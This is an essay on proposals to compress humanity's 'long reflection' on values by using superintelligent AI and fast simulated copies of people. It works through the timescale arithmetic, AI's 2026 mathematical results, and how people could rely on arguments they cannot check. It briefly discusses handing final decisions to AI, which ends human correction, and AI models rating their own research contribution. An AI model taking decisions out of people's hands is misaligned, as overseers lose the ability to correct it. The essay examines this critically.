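# Using superintelligent AI and fast simulated copies of people to think on humanity's behalf

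## What is being proposed, and where did the idea come from?

Superintelligent AI is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some writers on the long-term future think it could do most of the research and reasoning on questions humanity has never settled, such as what makes a life go well, which beings matter morally and what a good future would contain. Others would add simulated copies of living people, run much faster than real time, for the deliberation that only those people could do for themselves. Both ideas come from an older proposal called the long reflection, a period in which humanity works out what is valuable before it takes irreversible steps.

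Suppose a society can send settlers and machines to other stars, and the first settlements will determine who controls which parts of space for a very long time. One faction wants to fill space with as many blissful lives as it can hold. Another cares about art and ordinary human flourishing. A third is happy to leave the rest of the galaxy alone as long as Earth's forests and oceans survive. The factions have argued for decades, and none has changed its position.

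The society could keep debating the question, for centuries if necessary, and launch nothing in the meantime. It could ask superintelligent AI and receive an answer, with the reasoning, a few weeks later. Or its citizens could have fast simulated copies of themselves consider the question. The copies would read, argue and change their minds for what feels to them like centuries, and report back within a few weeks.

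Now suppose all three methods reach the same conclusion, word for word. The citizens' own descendants would have reasoned their way to it over centuries of argument, while the copies would have done so with minds very like the citizens' own, and the AI would have done so without any human doing the reasoning. Would the citizens have equal reason to accept the conclusion in each case? That is a question about authority. It is separate from whether AI or copies can do this sort of thinking, and from whether anyone could rely on work too long or too hard to check.

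### The long reflection

The philosopher William MacAskill laid out the idea in two interviews in 2018, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the main passages. MacAskill started from the fact that people have often been confident and wrong about morality. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery even though he was brilliant and cared a great deal about ethics. People today probably hold beliefs that their descendants will find just as bad, and MacAskill did not want humanity to spread them into space. He argued that humanity should first reduce the risk of extinction to nearly zero, then keep as many options open as it can by holding off from settling space or building civilisation to any one plan. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value.

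MacAskill compared this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. The comparison is roughly right if humanity lasts ten billion years, because 10,000 years is a millionth of that, and a millionth of an 80,000-hour working life is about five minutes. In the second interview he suggested perhaps a million years.

Other versions soon followed. In the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues described a period of "perhaps tens of thousands of years", and left open whether humanity is ever likely to be in a position that calls for one. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, made it the second of three phases in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe, then takes its time "to reflect upon what we truly desire" (quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*), and only afterwards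 sets about achieving its potential. Ord's figure for the length of the reflection was "centuries (or more)", according to EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection*. He also took a more hopeful view of the past than MacAskill's Aristotle example might suggest. *The Long Reflection* (Ord 2020), an extract from the book, points to a decline in persecution over the centuries and a marked rise in political equality, but counts the treatment of billions of animals in the meat industry among the injustices that remain.

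None of these figures is an estimate of how long the thinking would take, and nobody extrapolated from the rate of progress in moral philosophy. MacAskill reasoned from the size of the future to how long humanity could acceptably wait. Ord did something similar in 2026, in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* by the writer Wei Dai. He wrote that he would ideally want thousands of years, and had calculated millions of years as the upper bound before delay would lose an appreciable fraction of the future. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) had objected that lack of time was never the main problem. In Dai's view, humans are bad at philosophy, do not realise how bad, and are easy to manipulate, so even well-meaning AI that did the thinking for them might not make things turn out fine. Ord was very sympathetic, and saw Dai's correction and his own reflection as parts of the same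 thing.

AI had a modest role in the idea from early on. MacAskill wanted AI systems to do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps devise new experiences to inform people's judgement. People would still make the judgements, or would hand that task to AI gradually, maybe over a very long time. He thought that simply telling AI to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". Ord, in the same exchange with Dai, said he had always pictured the reflection happening *before* superintelligence, because humanity does not have to run the risk of building it. People could use narrower and safer tools instead, such as theorem provers and Wikipedia. He believed MacAskill had meant this too, but that is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's second interview, where his example of what not to do starts from a world in which obedient AI already runs the economy.

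### From ten thousand years to a few weeks

*Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024), a guide to writing on the subject, reports in its fourth footnote that more recent discussion took seriously a reflection of "just weeks rather than years or millenia". Aldred gave no argument for this timescale and could not cite one, because the discussions were private. The footnote is therefore good evidence that some people in the field had changed their minds about the timescale, but very little evidence that they were right to.

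Aldred also wrote in that note that clock time is probably a poor measure of a reflection's length if very fast AIs do most of the work. A mind's subjective time, the time it experiences, equals the calendar time that passes in the outside world multiplied by the mind's speed relative to a living brain. A copy running a thousand times faster than a living brain would get through about 2.7 years of thought each day. To fit MacAskill's 10,000 years into four weeks, a copy would have to run about 130,000 times faster than the living person it came from, who would age four weeks in that time.

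Adding more minds has a different effect from speeding one up. A million minds working in parallel at human speed for four weeks do about 77,000 person-years of work, but none of them has thought about anything for longer than four weeks. That may not matter for checking a long list of arguments. It matters a lot if the work has to go in sequence, where someone meets an objection, gives up a belief, and only then can see which other beliefs they have to give up. Some evidence also arrives only in calendar time, however fast the thinkers are. If the factions want to know how children turn out in a new kind of community, they have to wait for the children to grow up. How much labour AI could supply in a few weeks is a separate question that depends on hardware and algorithms.

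A reflection of this kind differs from Ord's plan in more than speed. It cannot start until somebody has built superintelligence, whereas Ord wants to postpone superintelligence until humanity understands the risk. MacAskill has meanwhile moved to a broader idea that is compatible with reflecting before or after superintelligence is built. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for Forethought, the research nonprofit where he now works, treats the long reflection as one form of "viatopia", his word for any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. He thinks the transition to superintelligence has already begun, and he wants some such picture to guide people through it.

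### What the AI would be doing

The AI's role is central to these proposals. They mostly assume human-controlled AI, which works on the questions people set and leaves them able to correct it, stop it and decide what to do with its answers. Such an AI can still argue with people, as long as they keep those powers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in April 2026, MacAskill described a range from an AI that is purely an extension of its user's will, like a hammer, to one with goals wholly its own that people might trust with the entire world. He wanted something in between, which might push back on a request or help a person reflect.

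Within that limit, an AI could act as an adviser. A citizen from the bliss faction explains her view, the AI makes the best case against it, and she makes up her mind. This is close to the arrangement MacAskill favoured in 2018. An AI could also act as a researcher, working on a question separately and reporting its findings. It might go through every known argument about whether creating happy people makes the world better, invent a few thousand more, and report which ones withstand scrutiny. The citizen chooses the question and receives the result, but she does not follow the steps in between and perhaps could not.

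A stand-in does something else again, because its job is to think as one particular person would. Lukas Gloor, a writer on ethics, described such an arrangement in a comment beneath Aldred's list. A person sits in a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser, and can run experiments in virtual reality on copies or near-copies of themselves. One copy might meet the same philosophers in a different order, another might live as someone of a different sex or class. The copies can write up what they learned, for the person to weigh. Or the person can give one of them the authority to choose their values outright, if they trust the set-up and the insight seems too hard to put into text. Those are very different powers. With the write-up, the copy is a witness. With the authority, it has replaced the person on the one question where replacement seems most doubtful. (How anyone would make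 such a copy, from a brain or from a pile of someone's writing, is a further problem.)

Last, an AI could make the decision itself. Forethought has published a defence of handing over decisions in this way, partly because the quality of decisions may matter more than who takes part in them. Once people can no longer take the decisions back, they no longer control the AI, and an argument for using AI as a researcher does not extend to this case.

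### Objections to the slow version, and whether speed helps

Critics objected to the long reflection, partly because of its length, well before anyone publicly proposed compressing it. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) asked why 500 generations should give up gains for people further removed from them than they are from the builders of the pyramids. This objection mostly disappears if the wait is a month. On Ord's and MacAskill's figures, the far future would lose little by waiting. The burden falls on the people who live through the wait, and a fast process would spare them.

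Stocker also doubted that everyone would keep waiting. If being first to settle the galaxy is valuable enough, some group will go early. Everyone can foresee this, which makes going first even more tempting, so only authoritarian institutions could keep the reflection going. The economist Robin Hanson went further in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He pointed out that small local choices, made by many people at once, add up within a few decades to changes that would be enormously difficult to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war, and he thought it would amount to world government.

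Ord calls this a straw man. He says that he and MacAskill proposed only to delay radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, not to freeze all change. The reply seems fair, but someone would still have to stop every ambitious state and company from taking those steps for thousands of years, and Ord's narrower list does not make that easy.

A short reflection needs such enforcement only briefly. Stocker anticipated this reply and called it the best one to his argument. He took two figures from the literature on simulated worlds: all the human thinking ever done comes to about 10³⁶ operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² each second. Such a machine could repeat all that thinking in a millionth of a second, and a reflection might take days. But he answered that someone has to build the machine first, and humanity can ruin things while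 building it. I think he is right, at least about the race, since speed only makes it happen earlier. Central control also remains a problem, because whoever runs the computers could choose the questions and whose copies take part, and a few weeks might be long enough for that to matter.

Stocker's main objection was that humanity may have to make several momentous decisions just to become safe enough for the reflection that is supposed to precede them. For example, ending the threat of nuclear war might require a global government. MacAskill's well-informed reflectors might need enhanced minds, but whether to enhance human minds is one of the questions they are supposed to reflect on. The fast version makes this problem worse because people must first build superintelligence, before they have thought through whether to do so.

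Hanson also worried that people would grow used to a static world of debate and come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could block the change, and the regime might last forever. A month is too short for a society to form such habits, but the copies would live through the 10,000 years. They could become attached to endless discussion, as Hanson feared people would, and then advise everyone else.

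Speed deals with the worry that a long reflection would cause stagnation, because an economy can carry on as usual during a month of simulated debate. Larks (2022) raised this worry in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a criticism of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which recommends "many centuries" of reflection before humanity spreads to the stars. Larks read the plan as hostile to economic growth, while admitting that it does not clearly forbid growth. He argued that commerce and physical problems keep people's thinking grounded in reality, and that without them beliefs would spread because they are fun to hold or because doubters suffer socially. His evidence is mostly analogy: Japan closed itself to the world for two centuries without any great advance that Larks knew of, and universities seemed to him more prone to conformity than firms.

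Using AI and simulated people this way does not solve the problem of conformity. Thousands of copies of one person share that person's blind spots, and thousands of instances of one AI model may also share the same ones. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* argued that moral progress seems to have come from many people with different blind spots correcting one another, and that a few very prolific AI systems could come to dominate that network.

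Thinking faster does not help if more thinking is the wrong remedy. Stocker suspected that philosophy depends on the circumstances in which it is written. Thucydides wanted to write a possession for all time, and could do it only because he lived in a particular place under particular pressures. A copy in a quiet simulation would face few pressures, or artificial ones. Stocker also doubted that there is a single answer to find. Following Isaiah Berlin, he noted that the classical and Christian ideals have failed to merge in two thousand years. Faster thinkers might only learn sooner that these ideals never will. In 2018, MacAskill had suggested a compromise for disagreements that persisted, with some parts of civilisation devoted to art and flourishing and others to bliss. Fast copies might draw up the terms quickly, but the factions would still have to decide whether to accept their shares.

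## How much research and reasoning could AI do for people?

Intellectual labour means research, reasoning, criticism and planning. It does not include deciding what to do, or doing it. The argument that AI could supply nearly all the intellectual labour of a long reflection has four premises:

1. AI will do this work at least as well as the best human researchers.
2. Once one such AI exists, people can run many copies of it, each much faster than a human researcher.
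3. People can go on choosing the questions while the AI works on them.
4. Progress on those questions is slow mainly because too little thinking goes into them.

If all of this is true, the factions that disagree about settling space could get centuries' worth of research from a few weeks of computing. AI companies already run many instances of the same model at once, so the claim about copying needs little defence. The claim about quality seemed bold at the start of 2025, but much of it has since come true in mathematics. It is harder to show that a shortage of thinking is what limits progress. That could be true of number theory but false of medicine, and ethics might resemble either.

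### Counting researcher-years

Three numbers determine how much work a group of AIs does in a year:

researcher-years per calendar year = number of instances × speed × relative quality

Speed here compares a year of an AI's work with a year of a human researcher's, so it includes the hours worked. A person might do research for 2,000 of the nearly 8,800 hours in a year, so an AI that thinks at the same pace as a person but never stops has a speed of about 4. Relative quality is the number of hours of a good human researcher's work that one hour of the AI's work is worth.

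Suppose a company runs 100,000 AI instances at 50 times human speed, each as good as a competent researcher. They would do 5 million researcher-years of work per calendar year, or about 96,000 a week. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that there are roughly ten million working human researchers, so the company would do about half as much research as all of them. If every instance worked on ethics for a week, they would do as much work as a thousand moral philosophers do in 96 years.

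The three numbers being multiplied are not interchangeable. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and schooling, yet in some fields the exceptional ones are hundreds of times as productive as their peers. A slightly better AI might therefore accomplish far more than twice as many copies of the old one. If a problem needs an idea that a model cannot come up with, a million copies of the model will not solve it. Copies of one model also tend to try the same things, so the millionth adds much less than the first.

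### What fast thinking leaves slow

Researchers also wait for cells to grow, collect observations and try to get busy colleagues to read a draft. If a share *p* of a project speeds up *s* times while everything else goes at its old pace, the project takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of the time it used to take. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much extra processors will help. If a project used to take ten years, nine of them spent on thinking, and thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, those nine years shrink to a little over three days. The other work still takes a year, so the project runs only about 10 times as fast. If thinking took up 99% of the original ten years, the other work would take about five weeks and the whole project 40 days, which is about 91 times as fast.

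| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | New length of a ten-year project | Limit, however fast the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 years | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 year | 10 |
| 99% | 91 | 40 days | 100 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 7 days | 1,000 |

Past a certain point, making thinking faster barely speeds up a project as a whole. If thinking takes 90% of the project's time, making it a thousand times faster speeds up the project 9.9 times, and making it a million times faster raises that to just under 10. Combining the thousandfold speed-up with halving the time spent on everything else would speed up the project 19.6 times.

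This severely limits the four-week reflection, with its speed-up of about 130,000, because everything that cannot be sped up also has to fit into those four weeks. A single study that follows people for a year would take too long.

Some of the questions seem to require observation. Which beings matter morally depends partly on which of them can feel, and researchers have to work with crabs to learn whether crabs feel pain. Answering whether it is good to create happy people, however, may require hardly any observation.

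Some experiments also have to run in sequence. If researchers design each of twenty experiments using the results of the one before, extra copies cannot start any of them early.

Human review is another limit. If each of the company's 5 million researcher-years produced one report, a person who read ten reports a day would need almost 1,400 years to read one year's output. AI could select and summarise reports, but then people would be relying on work they had never seen.

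Amdahl's law is a little too pessimistic for research, because it treats the share of work that can't be sped up as fixed. Theorists can keep working while a trial runs, and with enough thought they may find a way to do without the trial. The main uncertainty in the best-known forecast of accelerated research is how much extra thinking can make up for slow trials.

### A century of research in ten years

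MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort is growing about 600 times faster than human research effort. Each year, AI companies cut the cost of running a model of a given ability about 10-fold and increase their hardware for running models about 2.5-fold. Together, these let the AI "population" grow about 25-fold a year, or by 2,400%, while human research effort grows by about 4%. This comparison is between growth rates, so it would be the same even if AI did almost no research today.

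They then estimate how much AI research effort would grow in the ten years after it matches humanity's total, which in March 2025 they thought fairly likely to happen within a decade or two. In their conservative scenario, a shortage of power stops training runs from getting bigger, and AI does not set off a self-sustaining cycle of improvements to its own software. The hardware for running models still doubles every year and algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient, so research effort grows 5-fold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, training runs keep growing, AI does set off that cycle, and research effort grows about a hundred trillion-fold over the decade.

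Progress grows more slowly than research effort. The model allows for two kinds of diminishing returns that economists have measured in ordinary research: discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones ("fishing out"), and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work ("stepping on toes"). With both effects included, a century of technological progress in ten years requires about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. The conservative scenario would produce more than three hundred years' worth of progress.

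So far the model treats research as pure thought. To allow for experiments, equipment and trials that have to run in sequence, MacAskill and Moorhouse round the requirement up to 1,000 and multiply it by ten. Their conservative scenario still clears the resulting 10,000 easily. (They give its growth as ten million-fold in one place and ten billion-fold in another, but either would be plenty.)

The weak point is the factor of ten, which is a cautious assumption and not derived from data. Using it also assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Under Amdahl's law, if more than a tenth of research time goes to work that can't be sped up, no amount of thinking can make research ten times faster, which is the speed-up needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

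They have three replies. First, overall progress is an average over fields, so mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could advance quickly even if particle physics made no progress. Second, a society with that much labour could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most informative experiments, and simulations could replace some experiments. Third, AI researchers would have advantages that no person has, such as the equivalent of a million years' training in an area of mathematics discovered five years ago.

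The point about designing better experiments is probably the strongest, because better experiments could reduce the share of research that is slow. The point about averages works for a forecast of technology as a whole, but it doesn't help someone whose question belongs to a slow field. For example, if a reflection has to settle which animals can feel, extra theorems can't make up for missing experiments.

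MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for a tenfold speed-up, perhaps thirtyfold or more, which is also far below the 130,000-fold speed-up that a reflection lasting weeks would need. Such a speed-up would be plausible only if the questions of the long reflection required almost no observation. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning alone, and they include new theories of justice and population ethics in their list of what the past century produced. But they make no separate estimate for such fields.

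People are also part of the slow share. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis happening ten times faster, so that it lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course of action.

If people keep choosing the questions for AI to reflect on, the time they take to choose could slow the process. A faction might ask whether happiness is all that matters, get an answer in an hour, and then need a month to decide what to ask next. People could avoid the delay by handing over a long list of questions at the start, but they would then be choosing the later questions without having learned anything from the earlier answers.

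### Skills that need practice

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI which gets very good at AI research will not soon get very good at everything else, though forecasts like this one usually assume it will. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects that AI improving itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its tests while learning much less about the world outside than its scores suggested.

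Reed argues that today's models become good at what they can practise, and that companies have to build the practice tasks one at a time. Mechanize, a firm that makes such tasks, says each one takes a single engineer a week and targets a single failure in a leading model. The internet holds a huge record of people doing programming work, but for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning a job from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently from data does not help if the data do not exist.

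Reed gives two reasons to doubt that AI could generate its own practice. The first is that a system that does not yet understand a task cannot reliably grade its own attempts. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a standard test. The second, drawn from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that whether a product is any good depends on the preferences of millions of buyers. They reveal those preferences only by buying or not buying, so the information does not exist until the product is on sale. Reed concludes that superintelligence will have to come through slow and expensive use of AI across the economy. Reed acknowledges that the essay is partly guesswork and calls it "bombastic".

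The shortage of data looks less serious for philosophy than for running a company. Reed's examples are things like choosing between drone designs, closing a funding round and becoming president. Philosophers write arguments, publish objections and reply to them, and libraries hold more than two thousand years of the results. As with computer code, the text is the work itself, so a model trained on philosophy has seen the work as well as commentary on it.

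Philosophy is harder to grade than business, though, because a philosopher may never find out that a theory is bad, whereas a firm learns within a year or two that a product is. AI could practise writing arguments that philosophers rate highly, but their ratings are exactly the kind of target that Reed worries about. Putting such an AI to work in the economy wouldn't help much either, since market results don't show whether a philosophical theory is correct.

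### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematics has neither problem, because what mathematicians write is the work itself and a computer can check the result. It is also the field where AI has come closest to showing that it can match the best human researchers.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a particular function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that one might come in 2050 with AI's help. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the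 Millennium problems, a famous set of seven that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as experts had already written it down, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

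In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of what he and Claude each did. Alpöge had them work on a combination of two ideas that appeared together in a much simpler setting, and he guided them to the right full-scale counterpart. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November.

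The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw the same events as a triumph of collaboration. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done it alone, and that an exceptional mathematician steered the work for months. That fairly describes how this proof came about, but one successful partnership cannot show what Claude would have managed without Alpöge. Marcus also had not heard of any new technique in the proof, but he was writing two days after its release, and Alpöge's statement describes at least one suggestion from Claude that Alpöge thought would astonish other number theorists.

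The division of labour was similar for a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which Google DeepMind published in December. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but in some larger number systems this fails, and an object called the class group measures how badly. The conjecture predicts statistics for these groups, such as that in one family of number systems, a part of the group called the "5-torsion" has an average size of exactly 2. Mathematicians settled the corresponding case for the prime 3 in 1971. For 5, they had not even shown that the average was finite, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). A team of AI agents proved that it is 2 and wrote out the main theorems in Lean. DeepMind credits the discovery to the agents, which worked under the guidance of one mathematician, Carlo Pagano, according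 to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

If every project needs a mathematician like Alpöge or Pagano to guide it, a company can have only as many good projects as it has such mathematicians, however many AI instances it runs. But OpenAI released several hundred results at once in October, and it is hard to believe that an expert of that calibre guided each one, which suggests that some projects don't need one. OpenAI has published little about its methods, though. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, for one of its November papers, the company did not disclose the computing time, the model's instructions, or how far people steered the result.

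That paper was one of a group that changed the theory of linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan when the costs and constraints are all linear. Airlines use linear programming to assign aircraft to routes. Mathematicians already had efficient algorithms for it, but the number of arithmetic steps grew with the number of digits in the data. OpenAI's AI found a strongly polynomial algorithm, in which the number of steps doesn't depend on the number of digits.

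The November results also allow a rare comparison with human work on the same problems. The mathematician Gil Kalai ran two large open collaborations online, in 2010 and 2015–16, each on one famous conjecture, and neither succeeded. On 24 November OpenAI released papers that settled both conjectures. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes the disproof of the first, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says roughly that a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid.

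Brute force does not explain all of this. For decades mathematicians had asked how many colours it takes to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four are too few. When OpenAI's AI proved that five are also too few, the computer scientist William Gasarch assumed that it had searched for a bigger network. It had instead adapted an older idea about well-behaved colourings so that it applied to every colouring, as Gasarch (2026) explains in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*.

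The October batch included a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists examined the proof and found no new concepts in it. The mathematician Alexander Dunn, some of whose own techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). This is good evidence for the claim that thinking is the scarce resource, at least in mathematics, because the ideas were already in print and nobody had put them together. Other fields with large literatures, perhaps including philosophy, may contain similar connections.

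All this may not prove that AI has left human mathematicians behind. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's announcement. He says the draft still has problems, and others are working through it. If it holds up, one person will have come close to proving the hypothesis first.

Finding a proof is only part of the work. Computers took about a day to check Alpöge's proof, but mathematicians expect to spend months finding out how it works. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Tao wants his profession to put less weight on being first to a proof and more on digesting and explaining proofs. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go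 further, arguing that a proof has to give people insight and that the AI proofs have given none.

That definition seems too strong, since the theorem is true whether or not anyone understands why, and people studying the quasi-Riemann proof have started to understand it. But whether research has to produce understanding does affect how long it takes. AI has already enormously cut the time needed to reach a true statement, while much of the work of getting a person to understand it still happens at human speed. People who ask what they should value will often want to understand the answer.

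### Software and AI research

In most jobs, the work is less self-contained than a proof. Programmers write code, but they also have to decide what to build, test it, review one another's changes and get their own approved.

Suppose coding takes up a third of the time needed to release software, and AI makes coding three times as fast without speeding up the rest. By Amdahl's law, programmers would then release software only about 29% faster. If coding took no time, they would still release only 50% more. The extra code might even slow the rest down, because somebody has to review it.

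AI companies have the strongest motive to remove such obstacles in AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" is the second-highest step on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, and means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but it at least collaborated on more than 90%. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each type, and separate instances of Claude rated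 the degree of automation.

A company's models rated their own contribution, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. But generous ratings wouldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, unless the way the models rated their contribution changed.

How much Claude speeds up research depends on more than the 26% of the work it leads. Suppose each task takes equal time and Claude does its 26% a thousand times faster than people would, while everything else stays the same. Research as a whole would then go 1.35 times as fast. If the further 64% or so on which Claude collaborates also went twice as fast, research would go about 2.4 times as fast. These speeds are hypothetical, since Anthropic's estimate does not include real ones.

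By the same arithmetic, a low figure today is weak evidence about the near future. Automating the first half of a job can at most double its pace, whereas going from 90% to 99% can multiply the pace by nearly ten. A field could see modest gains for years while AI did most of its tasks, then speed up dramatically as the last few human steps were automated. That final speedup won't happen if one of those steps is an experiment or requires a person's approval.

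### From theorems to questions of value

People who disagree about much else in AI agree that the Riemann proof generalises as far as results can be checked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, took the proof as a sign that AI can get very good at anything people can definitely test. Marcus compares it to Deep Blue's victory at chess and thinks the reaction is overblown, mainly because mathematics offers formal checking and other fields do not. They disagree about how much of what matters can be tested. Williams leaves open the possibility that an AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

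Checking makes it useful to run many copies of an AI. Suppose an AI finds a correct proof once in every thousand attempts. In 10,000 attempts it will produce about ten correct proofs, and a checker can pick them out so that nobody has to read the rest. If there is no checker, running more copies produces more good arguments and more bad ones, and somebody still has to tell them apart.

This happens to a small extent even in mathematics. OpenAI released some of its October results without a Lean version and warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

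Much work in ethics is more like mathematics than people tend to assume. Philosophers have proved that no way of ranking populations can satisfy every principle on certain short lists of attractive principles. AI could prove more such theorems and check the proofs in Lean. It could also look for contradictions in a faction's stated commitments, or construct cases in which a principle has consequences that its supporters would hate. People can check each of these results even if they could never have found it themselves. None of this work needs experiments, so the enormous researcher-year figures might translate into real progress here.

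Once the theorem is proved, somebody still has to decide which principle to give up. That requires weighing how bad each loss would be, and a proof checker can't verify that judgment. More labour helps up to a point, since it can show what follows from each choice and which arguments for it fail. Success in number theory is weak evidence that AI would weigh the losses well, but it does show that AI can produce original and very long chains of reasoning. A few years ago, many people would have said AI could never do philosophy because it couldn't reason in this way.

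An answer can also matter less than people expected when they asked the question. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture interested people partly because of what it implied about the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. It turned out to be false, but the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts doubts that the result has much practical importance. The number of dimensions in the smallest counterexample is about 10¹⁹ digits long, and as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, real software does not follow the simplified procedure that the conjecture was about. The AI answered exactly what people had asked, and specialists could see how little the answer mattered because they knew the field well. A faction that asked AI whether bliss is the only good might get an equally precise answer to a slightly wrong question, and would need some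 understanding of its own to notice.

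## How could people rely on answers they cannot check?

A computer checked every line of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to trust Claude, or even understand the proof, to know it was correct. No program can do this for an argument that bliss is the only good. A citizen from one of the factions can look for mistakes in the argument, but if she finds none, she doesn't know whether it is sound or she missed something.

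Longer arguments make this worse. Suppose an AI gives her a 50-step argument in which each step has a 99% chance of being sound. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that all 50 are sound is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. With 500 steps, it is below 1%. To be 95% sure that all 50 steps are sound, she would need each one to be about 99.9% reliable.

An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, and philosophers seldom rest a view on a single chain of reasoning. If three unrelated 50-step arguments reach the same conclusion, there is about a 94% chance that at least one is sound. But arguments for the same view are rarely unrelated. If all three wrongly assume that one person's happiness can make up for another's misery, they are all unsound.

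In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, sorts research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only need to see whether a number went up, such as a model's score on a test. In ordinary science they run experiments, and in mathematics they check proofs. When the subject is philosophy or the long-term future, they can do little but think it over, which has produced much less agreement and clear progress. Carlsmith thinks parts of alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, are as hard to evaluate as philosophy.

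People do know some things they can't test. Hardly anyone believes that the universe appeared five minutes ago, complete with fossils and memories, though no observation could rule it out. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, uses examples like this to argue that AI could know such things too. Evolution never selected anyone for getting philosophy right, yet people acquired some ability at it, so AI that people deliberately train in philosophy might do better. The blogger gives 60% odds that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. That would not be enough for the citizen, who has to work out whether the particular AI in front of her has done so. (Whether she should accept a moral conclusion on someone else's word at all is a further question.)

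### An AI that is bad only at philosophy

Philosophy is hard to grade, so it is hard to train AI to do it well. Wei Dai has long worried that AI might therefore become far better than people at science and engineering while remaining mediocre at philosophy. People would then gain much more power without getting better at deciding how to use it.

One reply is that AI only has to be good enough at philosophy to defer to people on philosophical questions, and to act sensibly until they make up their minds. If someone's assistant thinks a hundred times faster than she does but has no talent for philosophy, she can still expect him to bring moral questions to her.

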